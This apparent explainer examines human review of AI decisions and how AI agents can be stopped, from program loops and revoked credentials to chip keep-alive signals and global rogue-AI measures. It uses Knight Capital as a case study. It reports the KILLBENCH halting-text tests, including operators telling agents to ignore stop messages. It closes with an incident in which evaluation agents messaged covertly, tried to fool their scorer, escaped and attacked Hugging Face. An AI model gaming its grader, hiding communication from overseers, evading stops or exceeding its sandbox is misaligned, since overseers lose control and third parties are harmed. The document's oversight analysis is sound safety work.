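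There are reasons for human review besides accuracy. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) points out that staff can respond to current information and changing goals, and that people whom a tool labels "high-risk" may strongly prefer a human's discretion.

The reply answers the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but it does not answer most of Green's complaint about the law. A statute can require an agency to appoint a reviewer much more easily than it can require the reviewer to be good. The EU's AI Act names automation bias, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the bias will be difficult to prove in a particular case, because someone has to establish what the unbiased decision would have been. Even experts may disagree about that when the decision concerns fairness in hiring.

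### What makes review better

Giving reviewers independent information has the best experimental support. In a trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal was independent of ChatGPT but still came from AI, so it would presumably help less if all the models made the same mistake.

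Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers simulated this by combining judgments people had already made, and compared it with the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises one person. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

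The gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers, at the cost of accepting more of its wrong ones:

| When the AI disagrees with the first person | Correct final answers, AI as adviser | Correct final answers, second person decides |
|---|---:|---:|
| The AI is right | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong | 80% | 47% |

Across all cases, the separate judgments were 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. If those gaps stayed the same, the advantage would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53%. A procedure that improves decisions when the system is working normally could therefore make them worse when the system is badly broken, which is when an organisation would want to stop the system.

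The evidence for giving reviewers more time is weaker. Among the pathologists, time pressure affected how large their errors were but not how often they made them. The amount of review an organisation needs is hard to predict from a system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed 29.6% human review and the other 39.2%.

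Human reviewers need authority, but it clearly isn't enough. The bail judges had the final say in every case, and most of them used it badly. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only when they also provide time, training, authority and subject expertise. That seems sensible, although it is based on fieldwork, not a trial of all four together.

### From approving to interrupting

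Reviewing an agent is usually harder than reviewing a single decision, because the reviewer has to follow a long series of steps. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, leaving a 7,230-word log for anyone checking how they reached the answer.

Reviewers who check only an agent's answer can miss mistakes in how the agent reached it. At the biology laboratory, an agent had to average the walking speeds of a group of fruit flies, but it used one fly to represent them all. By luck, the result was close enough to pass. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's work.

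Organisations have mostly limited how long their agents work without human intervention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Individual users are less consistent. Those interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) paid more attention when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time. Some chose to disengage from work that didn't seem worth the effort, while others disengaged without noticing.

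The most detailed public figures on how users respond to permission requests come from Claude Code, whose users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic. This does not by itself show carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users are also willing to say no, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan probably gives them more to judge, and they see far fewer plans than permission requests.

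Many users also turn off some or all approval prompts. About 62% have used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such workarounds to "approval fatigue".

As people gain experience with an AI agent, they seem to move from approving its actions towards watching it work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

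Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs attention. The Decoder, a technology news site, countered that these users grant the agent much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The comparison is also between accounts of different ages, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start.

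Most of the interruptions were for routine reasons rather than emergencies. In 32% of cases, users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Such an interruption works like a small kill switch, but the user's reason for it is usually closer to review. Interrupting also gives users practice. Someone who interrupts an agent every eleventh turn knows where the stop control is and that it works, whereas the manager of a system may never have used its emergency stop.

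The drawback is that the agent no longer waits for anyone. Human involvement also falls as tasks get more complex. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones.

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans have used the automated check by default. It reviews each action in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to prompting the user for approval. The check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and there may be no one watching when it misses one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

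### Supervision at machine speed

Watching an agent is useful only if the watcher can react in time. Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen argue in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) that people usually can't. They point out that Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that warnings of a nuclear attack were false alarms, had 30 minutes to decide, while many automated systems now act in milliseconds. They add that people get bored supervising machines and that no individual understands every part of a complex system.

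The objection is strongest when a single fast action can do irreversible damage, such as a transfer that no one can veto once it has gone through. It is weaker for slower work. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds and the very longest last more than 45 minutes, so an attentive user often has time to notice that something is going wrong, although an agent can delete a folder in much less than 45 seconds.

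Supervisors can see that a system is misbehaving without following every action. A researcher at a biology laboratory checked an agent's analysis of walking flies with a graph of their left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, the researcher can halt the analysis without reading any of the agent's code. This works only for errors that show up on the graph. If the agent shifts every label by one video frame, the results will be wrong, but the graph can still look right.

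Even a perfect graph would not help a supervisor stop a system that does its damage in milliseconds. Such a system needs a stop that triggers automatically, like those in chemical plants.

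## Where a stop can be applied to an AI system

An automatic stop still has to act on something, such as a program, a password, a network connection or a chip. Feldgoise and colleagues sort the options into intervention levels, from the hardware an AI system needs to the software through which it acts. At each level, an "intervention owner" has technical control of the switch, and this owner may be neither the system's developer nor the organisation using it. The accounts agent has at least three intervention owners, because the company runs its program, the bank issued its login, and an AI provider runs the model.

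### Seven points of intervention

The times in this table are rough. They start when the owner acts, so they don't include the time spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

| Where the stop acts | Who controls it | What halts | What keeps running | How fast | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program loop | Whoever runs the agent | The agent's next step | Jobs it has handed to other systems | At once, or after the current step | The unfinished task |
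| Credentials and tools | Administrators, and the services that issued the credentials | New actions that need those credentials | The agent's program, and actions already accepted | Seconds, or until a token expires | Anything else that shares the credentials |
| User account and model access | The model provider, or whoever runs a gateway to it | New requests to the model | Scheduled jobs, and agents that can switch models | At the next request | Everyone on the account |
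| Inference | The model provider or its cloud company | The model, for everyone those servers serve | Copies elsewhere, and jobs that don't need the model | Seconds to minutes | All customers of those servers |
| Network | Network staff, cloud companies, internet providers | Traffic over the blocked connections | Computation on the isolated machines | Milliseconds to minutes | Other services on those connections |
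| Chips | The data-centre operator | Whatever those chips are computing | The same model on other chips | Seconds | Other work on the same chips |
| Power | The data-centre operator | The whole site | Other sites | Seconds, once backup power is off too | Every customer of the site |

An agent's program works in a loop. It sends the model the task and a record of events so far, and the model returns a proposed action. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and starts again. The simplest stop is a check at the start of each round. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) tested an external stop combined with a cap on the number of rounds, a spending limit, a pause for human approval, and a "pattern breaker" for agents stuck repeating themselves. A check between rounds can't interrupt a command that is already running, such as the deletion of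 a large folder, so someone has to end the process to stop it.

Revoking credentials leaves the program running but cuts off its access to other systems. Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, works this way. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

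A company can also cut off an agent's access to its model. CrowdStrike, a security firm, introduced such a kill switch in November 2026. It works through a gateway that carries requests to the model. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* reports that the firm is still building controls for identities, apps, browsers and cloud systems. Without a model, the accounts agent could not decide on new payments, but the ones it had already scheduled would still go out.

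Halting inference affects many more people, because thousands of businesses may use the same model. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and advises organisations to plan for one.

Network stops can range from temporarily blocking one internet address to disconnecting many at once, according to Feldgoise and colleagues. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that Sentry, its hardware design for monitoring agents, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted boundary. That would answer the objection that people are too slow, but only for agents that try to cross the boundary. It would not stop an agent that pays the wrong supplier through its permitted connection to the bank, because that agent stays within the boundary.

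The lowest level at which a stop can be applied is the chips and their electricity supply. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches among the controls that data centres could adopt, along with limits on the connections between chips, which would hamper work that needs many chips at once. Cutting the power is the bluntest measure. It needs the operator's help because data centres usually have backup batteries and generators.

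Stops at the lower levels generally depend less on the agent's own software, but they disrupt more people. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore recommend matching the stop to the incident. If a malicious customer is misusing a commercial model, the provider can block that customer's address or account. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, several owners may have to combine broader measures. Anyone ordering a stop needs to know where the trouble originates, which measure will halt it with the least disruption, who owns that measure, and how to verify that it worked.

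Contact details are easy to neglect. The accounts agent's company might know that the bank should freeze a login and still spend Friday evening waiting for someone at the bank to answer the phone. The welfare office has an easier job if it runs the benefits system on its own servers, because it then owns almost every level where a stop can be applied.

### Keeping the stop outside the model

The company can stop the accounts agent by ending its program, which works regardless of how the model would have responded to a request to stop. Instructing the agent to stop whenever a manager tells it to is less reliable, because that instruction is only one piece of the text the model processes. The model might misinterpret it, or a malicious invoice might contain text that overrides it. A capable agent might even resist, a possibility that later sections examine.

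Experts at the 2026 Singapore meeting on AI safety said an interruptible agent must be unable to tamper with the mechanisms for stopping it. Their definition of interruptibility also covers redirecting an agent and reversing its actions. They advise developers to put shutdown controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, with the privileges of the underlying system. Singapore's technology regulator similarly recommends running kill switches on a separate control system. Huawei's rules for its HarmonyOS operating system forbid agents from disabling the functions that end a process.

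A control can be outside the model but still within the agent's reach. Suppose the company stops the accounts agent by placing a file named "stop" in a shared folder, and the program checks for that file before each round. The agent's duties include tidying shared folders, so it might delete the file as clutter, without meaning to avoid a stop. The program would then find no file and carry on.

It would be safer to store the setting where the agent cannot access it, and to require a "go" signal before each round. If the setting disappeared or the connection to it failed, the agent would stop. Engineers call this failing closed, and Hemingway recommends it. However, a fault in the control system would also stop an agent that is working properly. Nvidia's Sentry takes the separation further by monitoring agents from outside the computer that runs them.

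### Graduated response

A graduated response gives operators options short of a full shutdown. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework describes a "containment ladder" that first limits how often an agent can use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. Hall reports that the AI Kill Switch Act proposed in Congress covers throttling and suspension as well as shutdown.

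The company might first reduce the accounts agent's limit from 60 payments an hour to five. If the payments still looked wrong, it could block them but let the agent keep reading invoices, then suspend the agent, and finally shut it down. If every payment were wrong, about 30 bad payments would go out during a half-hour investigation at the old limit, and two or three at the new one.

The lower steps are useful when evidence is weak, because a mistaken slowdown does much less harm than a mistaken shutdown. They are less useful when a single action can do most of the damage. An agent limited to one command an hour could still delete the company's only copy of its contracts. Moving up one step at a time also gives a malicious agent longer to act, so operators need permission to go straight to the top step.

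### Tracing a stop through the accounts agent

Suppose a clerk notices at 4 p.m. that the accounts agent is paying one supplier's invoices twice. By then the agent has started a sub-agent to match payments to the ledger and scheduled a batch of payments for 6 p.m. The bank has also accepted another payment but not yet sent the money.

The company should first ask the bank to revoke the agent's login and disable the agent's passwords for the accounting software and the shared files. If the sub-agent uses the same credentials, it loses access too. If a monitoring program automatically restarts the agent after a crash, as is common, the restarted agent has no working credentials.

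Next, staff end the program loop. They should do this quickly because an agent whose login has failed may look for another way to finish its task, such as using a password left in a spreadsheet. Nvidia's OpenShell, which runs agents in enclosed environments called sandboxes, connects the two steps. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that restarting a sandbox invalidates its old credentials and that deleting it prevents a frozen agent from resuming.

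The company still has to find everything the agent started. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of success are not enough:

- A confirmed cancellation shows that a service received the request and may have tried to act on it. The underlying work may continue.
- The end of a process shows that one program has stopped. Its sub-agents, queued messages and scheduled jobs may be running elsewhere.
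- A revoked token, the digital pass that gives a program access, no longer works. But the agent may have used it earlier to create another token, or to set up an action that needs no further check.

The six o'clock batch could be an example of the last problem. If the bank checked the agent's login when it accepted the batch and doesn't check again before paying, revoking the login at four o'clock won't stop the payments. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) demonstrated related failures in software frameworks for building agents, including subtasks that kept running after a cancellation and tasks that kept running after a timeout.

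Staff can search the agent's logs and the schedulers of every service it used. This is much easier if the program recorded each sub-agent and job when it was created. An agent with broad access and no such record could have left a scheduled job almost anywhere.

Finally, the company has to deal with the actions already sent. Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that first retires the agent's authority, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each outside service then installs a "fence", which rejects any action that relies on the retired authority, including actions the service had accepted for later. The services also account for messages in transit between them. Otherwise they could miss a message if one service reported an empty outbox just before sending it and another reported an empty inbox just before receiving it.

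The researchers tested whether an action that an agent had scheduled before the stop would still go through. It did in both runs that only cancelled the task and in the one run that only retired the authority. The receiving system rejected it in both runs that added a fence, and also when the program restarted or an old process tried again. These were small tests of the researchers' own software, with no outside provider involved. For the protocol to protect the accounts agent's company, the bank would have to build a fence.

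The protocol reports one of three results: the old authority can cause nothing further, it still can, or its status is unknown. A timeout never counts as success. If a service does not disclose what it has accepted, the result remains unknown. Even the best result does not reverse completed payments, and recovering that money is a separate task.

### Work delegated to other agents

A company can search its own systems for leftover jobs, but agents also delegate work to agents that other companies run. Suppose the accounts agent passes scanned invoices to a document-reading agent at another firm, along with a token that opens the shared folder. That agent then gives a narrower token to a translation agent at a third firm. Some kinds of token let the holder create a narrower one without contacting the original issuer, so the issuer has no list of tokens to revoke.

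*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation in such chains a critical and largely unsolved problem. One partial remedy is a shared protocol through which services notify one another of revocations almost immediately. Another is to limit the number of operations a token allows. If the translation agent's token permits 20 file openings, the agent can open at most 20 files, however late the revocation notice arrives. An expiry time gives much weaker protection, because a fast agent can perform many operations before the token expires.

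*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a contractual "legal kill switch" in which revoking an agent's authority invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. This would depend only partly, if at all, on the agent's cooperation. It could settle who is liable for what happens next, but a server that has not been notified of the revocation will keep accepting the credentials. The legal rule therefore needs a technical system to notify servers.

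Revocation can also stop more than it should. If two companies use the same document-reading agent, one company's emergency should not halt the other's work. Under the requirements in *VERA* (2026), a company should be able to withdraw the specific permission it gave, but the agent should remain active if someone else has independently authorised it. The agent should stop once it has lost every source of authority, even if those sources were in different companies.

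In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a network of specialised agents that delegate work to one another. Stopping one agent would then achieve little. They write that making such a network interruptible requires reliably tracking every sub-process that an agent has started or delegated.

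Tomašev and colleagues propose a controlled market for agents, separated from the open internet. Each agent, and any agent it helped create, would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. Automatic circuit breakers could respond to warning signs such as a sudden surge in transactions between agents. They might first raise the cost of transactions or slow particular agents, and in the worst case pause all non-essential activity. The researchers would also let some automated safety systems stop agents, since people may react too slowly.

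This tracking seems feasible inside a market whose operator can refuse entry to unregistered agents, but nobody can do that on the open internet. The paper acknowledges that agents are economically valuable because they can affect the real world, and every connection that lets them do so is a possible way out of the market. Companies can take smaller steps on their own. For example, Anthropic's service for managed agents limits the levels of delegation and the number of agents that can run at once in a session.

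### Copies and alternative providers

A provider that serves a model only from its own computers can withdraw it from everyone, but a developer loses this ability once it publishes the weights for download. It can remove the file from its website, but anyone who already has a copy can keep running it, and there is no account to suspend. Whoever runs a copy can still stop that copy by ending the program, shutting down the computer or cutting the power. The developer cannot do this and may not know where the copies are.

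Using several providers causes a similar problem on a smaller scale. To keep a service running during outages, a company might set up its agent to switch to a second provider's model when the first stops responding. If the first provider cuts the agent off for dangerous behaviour, the agent would make the same switch and keep running. To prevent this, the agent's software would need to distinguish a deliberate stop from a technical fault, or the providers would need to tell each other about the stop.

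### Keep-alive signals in chips

Nitzberg has proposed a keep-alive signal for data-centre chips. If the authorities withheld it, any model running on those chips would halt, so they would not need to find each copy. Blocking the signal would also halt the model, so it would not help someone trying to keep a rogue system running.

Related proposals use a licence. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested AI chips that would work only with valid authorisation. According to HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, a group of scientists proposed that year adding a second processor that holds a cryptographic certificate, which a regulator might have to renew periodically. In such a design, the regulator would sign each renewal with a secret key, and the chip would check the signature before continuing.

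With the one-minute renewal interval that Nitzberg suggested, chips stop within a minute of the last message, but even a brief failure of the signal halts them all. A signalling service that worked 99.99% of the time would still be down for about 53 minutes a year. With a 30-day interval, chips would keep running through almost any outage, but a dangerous system could run for up to a month after the authorities decided to stop it.

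The signal would also give its controllers great power. HotHardware points out that such switches would be a tempting target for hackers, and that repressive governments could use them to shut down projects they disliked. Stealing the signing key could let someone keep chips running against the authorities' wishes, and disrupting the signal could stop everyone's chips. Withholding the signal from a data centre to stop a rogue agent would also stop other software on the same chips, such as a hospital's.

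According to Axios, versions of the licensing technology are available, but the think tank says they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate so that all such chips had the mechanism. Existing chips without the mechanism would offer a way around it until they wore out.

Keep-alive signals are easier to introduce in software. Zhu and Wang note that credentials that must be renewed regularly limit how long an agent keeps its authority after losing contact with its controller. The company running the accounts agent could adopt such credentials without any international agreement, at least for services that check them at every use.

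### Local and global stops

The RAND scientist Michael Vermeer called a local switch technically trivial and told Hall that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. These measures require defenders to know where the system is running. If it has copied itself to unknown computers in many countries, they cannot stop it by unplugging a particular machine.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice. The most drastic is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. One detonation would produce strong fields over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside them. The attack would also cripple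 power supplies, and other nuclear powers could mistake it for a first strike.

Another possibility is to shut down the internet, which engineers designed to survive the loss of many of its parts. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The large backbone networks could stop announcing the routes that traffic follows. The United States would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
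- The operators of the root servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine of the twelve operators have their headquarters in the United States, so this is more practical. But stored copies would keep most names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- Workers could physically disconnect the places where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 of these, as well as satellites, private links and over 600 active or planned undersea cables.

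Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected computer, and coordinate that work without the internet. Vermeer also considers releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue system or use up its computing resources, but regards this as speculative and possibly dangerous. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to provide a reliable solution, and that governments should plan together before a crisis.

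Vermeer's scenario is deliberately extreme, and intermediate cases may be more manageable. A model that needs hundreds of specialised chips can run in far fewer places than one that fits on a laptop, and the owners of those places can cut it off if somebody tells them in time. Vermeer thinks cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than using electromagnetic pulses when the targets are known and a worldwide effect is not needed.

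### Stopping a stranger's agent

When someone else's agent attacks a website, the site's owner has no control over the agent's program, credentials or computers. The owner can try to block its connection, but the agent can come back from another address. The owner can also change the text on the site, which the agent has to read.

Lee and colleagues built the KILLBENCH benchmark to test whether such text can make a malicious agent halt. They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests covering eight kinds of misuse, such as collecting personal data and spreading misinformation. The agents ran on several AI models, and in one version the agent's operator had told it to ignore any message to stop. The researchers placed a halting text in the second page each agent visited, then recorded whether the agent stopped immediately, before doing anything harmful. They excluded agents that had refused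 the request on their own.

One study compared four kinds of text for halting AI agents, averaging the results over 13 combinations of agent and model. A text refined by automated trials, which leads the agent to conclude that its task is illegitimate, halted 47.1% of the agents. A handwritten command halted 46.3%, a legal warning 22.6%, and a string of characters chosen by mathematical optimisation 3.7%.

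Halt rates varied widely around the averages. The refined text halted 98% of agents in the best combination, which used Grok-4.3. Across all four texts, the halt rate was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma 4. If the operator had told the agent to ignore halting messages, even the refined text worked only 16.4% of the time. An attacker can add that instruction in a minute, so the method offers little protection against anyone who expects it.

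The texts also stopped harmless agents. Agents using GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% of a set of harmless tasks with no halting text on the page, 22% with the refined text, and less than 1% with the handwritten command. A shop that put the command on every page would block its customers' shopping assistants along with the attackers.

Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only where misuse would do the most harm, such as on payment pages or pages for exporting data in bulk. That would spare many harmless agents, but not those with a legitimate reason to pay. The results are an upper limit on what a website owner could expect, because the test ensured that every agent that had not already refused would encounter the text. In actual use, an agent might skip the page or process it in a way that leaves the text out.

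## Detecting trouble and deciding to stop

Some stops take effect within milliseconds, but only after a person or a program has noticed a fault and decided to act. Stop latency is the time from the start of a fault until the stop has taken full effect. It is the sum of the time spent detecting the fault, deciding to stop, and carrying out the stop.

Suppose the accounts agent starts paying the wrong suppliers, making 60 payments an hour. A clerk notices after three hours, a manager takes 40 minutes to decide, and the bank takes 20 minutes to freeze the agent's login. The stop latency is four hours, and 240 wrong payments go out. Halving the time the clerk takes to notice would prevent 90 of them, while halving the time the bank takes would prevent 10.

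At a steady rate, harm grows in proportion to the total:

harm = harm per hour × (hours to detect + hours to decide + hours to take effect)

Delay does more harm if the fault spreads. When the hourly harm doubles every hour, the fourth hour accounts for 8/15 of the four-hour total, so stopping after three hours instead of four would prevent more than half the harm.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital sent millions of mistaken orders to stock markets in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission traced the cause in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

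Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. One function, unused since 2003, relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. In July 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so the missed server ran it without a working counter. That server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

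Knight had some warning. An internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the error between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, Knight's senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. But that account held trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit, and fell behind when volumes were high. Knight also had no procedure for halting the order software when it malfunctioned. Its technicians looked for the cause while the firm stayed connected to the markets.

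Knight lost an average of more than $10 million a minute, and staff seem to have spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the fault. They needed to find the eighth server to repair the fault, but they could have stopped the orders without knowing about that server. Stopping everything would have been expensive too, because Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares.

### Automatic limits and kill functions in trading

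The SEC already had a rule meant to prevent such losses. Rule 15c3-5, published in *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (Federal Register, 2010), requires brokers to have controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds. The controls must also be reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, and the chief executive must certify them. The SEC found that Knight had broken this rule.

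Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account in which the positions built up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The mistaken trades left it with positions worth about $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and sales. At the average pace, the positions would have passed the limit in about a second. One trading group elsewhere in the firm had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their limits.

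The European Union requires a kill function as well as automatic limits. Under its technical standard for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so a kill function would have done little for Knight unless staff had also stopped the software from sending new orders.

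An automatic limit greatly reduces the time needed to detect a fault and decide what to do, because people have made the decision in advance. A person with a button can respond to problems that nobody foresaw, but needs time to notice and understand them.

Limits can also measure the wrong thing. Knight limited how far an order's price could be from the market price. That limit did not apply to the 212 orders, which customers had placed before the market opened, and it would not have stopped a large number of orders at ordinary prices.

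A limit set too high never triggers, while one set too low blocks legitimate business, and staff are tempted to raise it. In *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, criticises some firms for setting limits at unreasonable levels. It also criticises some for lacking adequate procedures for temporary changes, including making sure that limits returned to their earlier values.

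### When a stop is worth its cost

Anyone deciding whether to stop a system has to weigh a fairly certain cost against an uncertain benefit. Let *C* be the cost of stopping, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent if the fault is real, and *p* the probability that it is real. The stop costs *C* either way and prevents *p* × *H* of harm on average, so it is worthwhile when:

*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *H*

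Suppose a stop costs $2 million and would prevent $50 million of harm. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 2 ÷ 50, or 4%, so the operator should stop the system even if there is a 95% chance that nothing is wrong.

Now suppose that faults occur in one of every 1,000 periods. An alarm detects 90% of them, but it also goes off in 1% of the periods without a fault. In a million periods, the results would be:

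| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fault | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No fault | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms are real, or 8.3%. Faults are so rare that false alarms far outnumber real ones, even though the alarm seems accurate. But 8.3% is still above the 4% threshold, so if the only choices are to stop or carry on, the operator should stop every time the alarm goes off. About eleven of every twelve alarms are false, but twelve stops would cost $24 million and prevent about $50 million of harm.

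This would be hard to keep up in practice. If each period is a day, the alarm goes off about every three months, but a real fault sets it off only about once every three years. There is a 42% chance that the first ten alarms will all be false. Operators see the $2 million lost to each false alarm but not the harm that a justified stop prevents, so those who judge the alarm by experience will tend to ignore it. The testers who approved dangerous commands more often after dozens of harmless requests may have learned a similar lesson.

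A quick investigation can reduce the number of false stops. Suppose a real fault causes $1 million of harm a minute for 50 minutes, and staff can find out for certain whether a suspected fault is real. If they investigate for *t* minutes and stop only if the fault is real, the average cost in millions of dollars is 0.083 × (*t* + 2), where 0.083 is the probability that the fault is real and 2 is the cost of stopping. This is less than the $2 million cost of stopping immediately if the investigation takes less than about 22 minutes. If the fault caused harm ten times as fast, roughly Knight's rate, staff would have only about two minutes to investigate.

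Adding a second alarm helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, which they would not be if both relied on the same faulty data. If both alarms are equally accurate and the operator stops only when both go off, 89% of stops are justified. The two alarms detect 81% of faults instead of 90%, but false stops fall from 9,990 to about 100 per million periods. On these figures, the average net benefit per 1,000 periods rises from about $23 million to $39 million.

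A cheaper measure is also justified at a lower probability of harm. If slowing the system down costs $200,000 and would prevent $25 million of harm, it is worthwhile when the probability of that harm is above 0.8%. The operator could slow the system as soon as an alarm goes off and investigate before stopping it completely.

The rule requires a failure rate, and nobody has a reliable one for a kind of accident that has never happened. It also counts all costs equally, no matter who bears them. A manager who stops a system unnecessarily has to explain the lost $2 million, but if the manager fails to stop a system that is causing harm, the harm may fall on another company.

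### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the attack shows that OpenAI staff had noticed related activity weeks earlier.

OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit flaws in software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages.

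Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that did so.

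On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The store failed on 4 July under the volume of agent activity, and the next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, although the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

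By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through another flaw in the store. They first extracted internal data from Hugging Face early on 11 July, a Saturday. That afternoon they ran their own commands on one of its machines, and in less than 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

Two events ended the attack, and OpenAI did not knowingly order either in response to it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected external process probably killed them. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

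Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts security signals. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but could not identify the model or its operator. It also said it had improved its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have delayed its response. When the company tried to analyse the attack, some commercial AI models refused because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker, so it used a model on its own computers.

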